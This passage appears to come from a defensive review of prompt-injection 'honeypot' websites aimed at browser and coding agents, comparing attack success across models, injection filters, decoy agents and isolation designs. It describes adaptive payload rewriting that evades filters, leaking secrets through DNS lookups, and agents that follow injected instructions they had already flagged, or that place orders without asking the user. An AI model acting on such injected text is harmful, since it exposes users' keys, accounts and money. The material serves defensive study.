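Agent honeypots would be harder to audit this way. PhishParrot began with 624 successful visits and 1,223 failed ones to learn from, and there is no comparable public collection for agent honeypots. PhishParrot also changes mainly its headers and network, which would not get it past a trap that checks a visitor's hardware or typing.

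Running the real product is the surest way to look like the targeted agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues paid 55 cents a visit. At that rate, sending one agent to all of PhishParrot's links would cost about $18,000, although shorter visits would cost less.

### Why one model is a poor test for another

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind PARALLAX, measured how much agents differ when an attacker adapts to each one. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

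| Model running the agent | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.4% |

An auditor who sees Claude Sonnet 5 ignore a payload learns little about what Kimi K2 would do with it. The site may also send the payload to only one model. Saving and inspecting what each agent receives is safer than judging a page by whether one agent obeys the payload.

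### Decoy agents with fake secrets

Zychlinski did not test the proposal for decoy agents. To catch the documentation trick, an auditor could store a different fake private key on the decoy's machine for each site it visits. If a key left the machine, or somebody later tried to use it, the auditor would know which site had taken it.

False alarms should be rare, because an honest site has no reason to collect the key. The method also works no matter how the attacker words the request.

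The absence of an alarm means much less, because the model may have resisted the payload, or the site may only spread false information without taking anything. A decoy with an easily fooled model would trigger more traps, but a site that targets a more resistant model might notice the difference and send the decoy a clean page.

### Filters that look for injected instructions

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, developed with Perplexity, that checks a page before the agent's model reads it. The filter divides a long page into pieces, checks them in parallel, and blocks the whole page if any piece looks like an attack. The agent gets a notice that the page was blocked. The notice leaves out the details, which might mislead the agent or help the attacker improve the payload.

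The filter caught 84% of the attacks in the researchers' tests, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was about 0.90 but dropped to 0.79 when the attacks were in parts of the page that the training data hadn't covered.

Filters generally have more trouble with attacks in plain view than with hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results of more than 20 detectors, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The average was about 92% for attacks in hidden form fields but only about 75% for attacks written into ordinary paragraphs. This helps cloaked pages, which can show the payload in plain view.

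BrowseSafe++, some of whose researchers are also at Perplexity, tested newer detectors. Most of its attacks came from real web pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. For each attacked page, the researchers made an otherwise identical copy without the attack. The table shows results for detectors that read the page's code. The missed-attack rates are calculated from the published scores.

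| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, had an advantage because the researchers trained it on other pages from the same collection. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large commercial models.

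Khodayari and colleagues found attacks on about one in 124,000 pages they scanned. At that rate, even BrowseSafe-Guard would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms for every real attack.

### Models can recognise an attack and still follow it

BrowseSafe++ also gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model had identified the page as an attack in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both identified the attack and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

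These rates somewhat exaggerate the danger, because the researchers told the agents not to pause for confirmation and counted partial compliance as following the instruction. Still, the results are a good reason to check pages in a separate step that can withhold them from the agent, rather than rely on the agent to protect itself while it works.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

To test the filter against a determined attacker, the researchers used language models to analyse each failed attempt and rewrite the payload. The target agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

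| | Without the filter | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completed its task when there was no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but nearly all the successful attacks used rewritten text that it let through. Although a website rarely gets 64 attempts at one visitor, an attacker can test payloads on a commercial agent in private, then have a site recognise that agent and send it the finished payload.

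The filter also disrupts legitimate work, since it flagged 6.9% of clean pages in this test. If its errors were independent, an agent that read 20 clean pages for one task would have about a 76% chance of losing at least one.

The user may not notice when an attack gets through. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, such as a file or message, the filtered agent also completed the user's task. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Filters are useful against crude and recycled attacks, but they aren't reliable enough to protect a bank account.

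### Telling the model not to trust the page

A developer can also mark page text as untrusted and warn the model about it. Chen and colleagues did this in their test of requests from sites' llms.txt files, which covered 66 requests and 118 questions. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the request.

| | Request removed | Request left in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50.0% | 56.9% | 6.9 points |
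| Warning that the material is untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% | 6.7 points |

The warning made the models slightly less likely to give the site's intended answer, but the effect was about the same with or without the request.

The result is uncertain because the test was small. With the warning, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 11.2 points. The models also varied, with the difference falling from 11.0 to 5.1 points for Phi-4 but rising from 8.5 to 11.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.

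A model might reasonably treat a site's description of its own products as information, even after a warning. The warning could work better against an order to send a password, which has nothing to do with the user's question. False prices and invented biographies are more like the requests in this test, so the warning probably offers little protection against them.

### Keeping accounts and secrets out of reach

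*What It Is, Not What It Says* quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, an agent's maker should assume that the model will sometimes obey a hostile page, and limit the damage this can cause.

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that doesn't share the user's cookies, history or stored data. A hostile page then couldn't use the agent to read the user's email through an existing login. But the agent also couldn't do legitimate work in the user's accounts unless the user logged in again, which removes much of its convenience. Another option is to replace broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail, but an agent might need dozens of them.

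The documentation trick needs a different precaution because the key was on the user's machine, not in a browser account. A coding agent could work in an isolated environment that contains only the files for its task. If the task requires a key, separate software could add the key to requests to the correct service without showing it to the model.

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a version of the rule that keeps websites from reading one another's data. The agent would keep a list of the sites and files that have contributed to its conversation:

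- If the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If the list has one site, the agent can send requests only to that site.
- If the list has two or more entries, the agent can't send any requests.

If an agent reads a hostile page and then the user's mailbox, it has two sites on its list, so it can't send the user's email to the attacker. But it also can't compare hotels on two sites and book the cheaper one, so a practical version would need exceptions.

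The rule gives less protection when the hostile site is the only one on the list, because the agent could still send that site anything the user had typed into the conversation. The rule would stop the documentation trick only if the output of a command on the user's machine counted as a separate entry, as files do in the proposal.

The rule would also have to cover indirect ways of sending data. In one attack, Trail of Bits leaked information through the address lookup for a made-up subdomain of an approved site. A list of approved sites is therefore not enough by itself.

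### Separating the planner from the page

An agent's maker can also use one model to plan and act and another to read untrusted text. Zychlinski suggested this arrangement, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a strict version. The planner can't see the untrusted parts of a page. It sends the reading model a question and accepts only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

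If the planner requests the number of guests who complained about noise, a hostile review can make the reader return 0 instead of 12, but it can't make the reader return an instruction to open another website. The method keeps instructions in the text from reaching the planner, but a false answer may still lead it to a bad decision.

The protection depends on correctly identifying the untrusted parts of the page. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, either the site's owner or a language model labels them, and one wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%. On a hostile site, the owner is the attacker, so the agent would have to treat the whole page as untrusted.

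Most defences of this kind assume an honest site that carries some hostile content, such as an advertisement or a comment. Chrome's agent, for instance, hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. *What It Is, Not What It Says* introduces INTACT, a system that shows the model one page element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't direct a click on the site's payment button. In tests on 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks.

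INTACT's design explicitly excludes attackers who control the site, so these results don't apply to an agent honeypot. Limits based on the user's task are more promising against a honeypot, because they don't depend on which part of the page is hostile. *Prismata* (2026) restricts what an agent sees and what it can do according to its task. For example, an agent that is only supposed to read documentation doesn't need to reset a password, regardless of who wrote the page.

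### Asking the user first

INTACT asks the user before it acts on content from a third party, so the attacks that got past its planner could at most produce a request for consent. *What It Is, Not What It Says* cites a test of another agent, Comet, in which researchers built an imitation of Walmart's online shop and asked Comet to order a watch there. Comet sometimes entered the user's stored payment and delivery information and placed the order without checking with the user first.

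If an agent asks for permission too often, users will approve its requests without reading them. Trail of Bits has the same concern about showing users every page before the model reads it, since few people will check a long document carefully. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, sending a message or sharing a password.

A person may also struggle to judge the request, because the same address shows them the clean page. The agent's software should therefore show the user exactly what the agent is about to send and to which domain, without relying on the model's summary. In the documentation trick, the user would then see a private key about to go to an unfamiliar website. A cloaked page with a false price is harder to catch this way, because the software would accurately show an amount the user has no reason to doubt.
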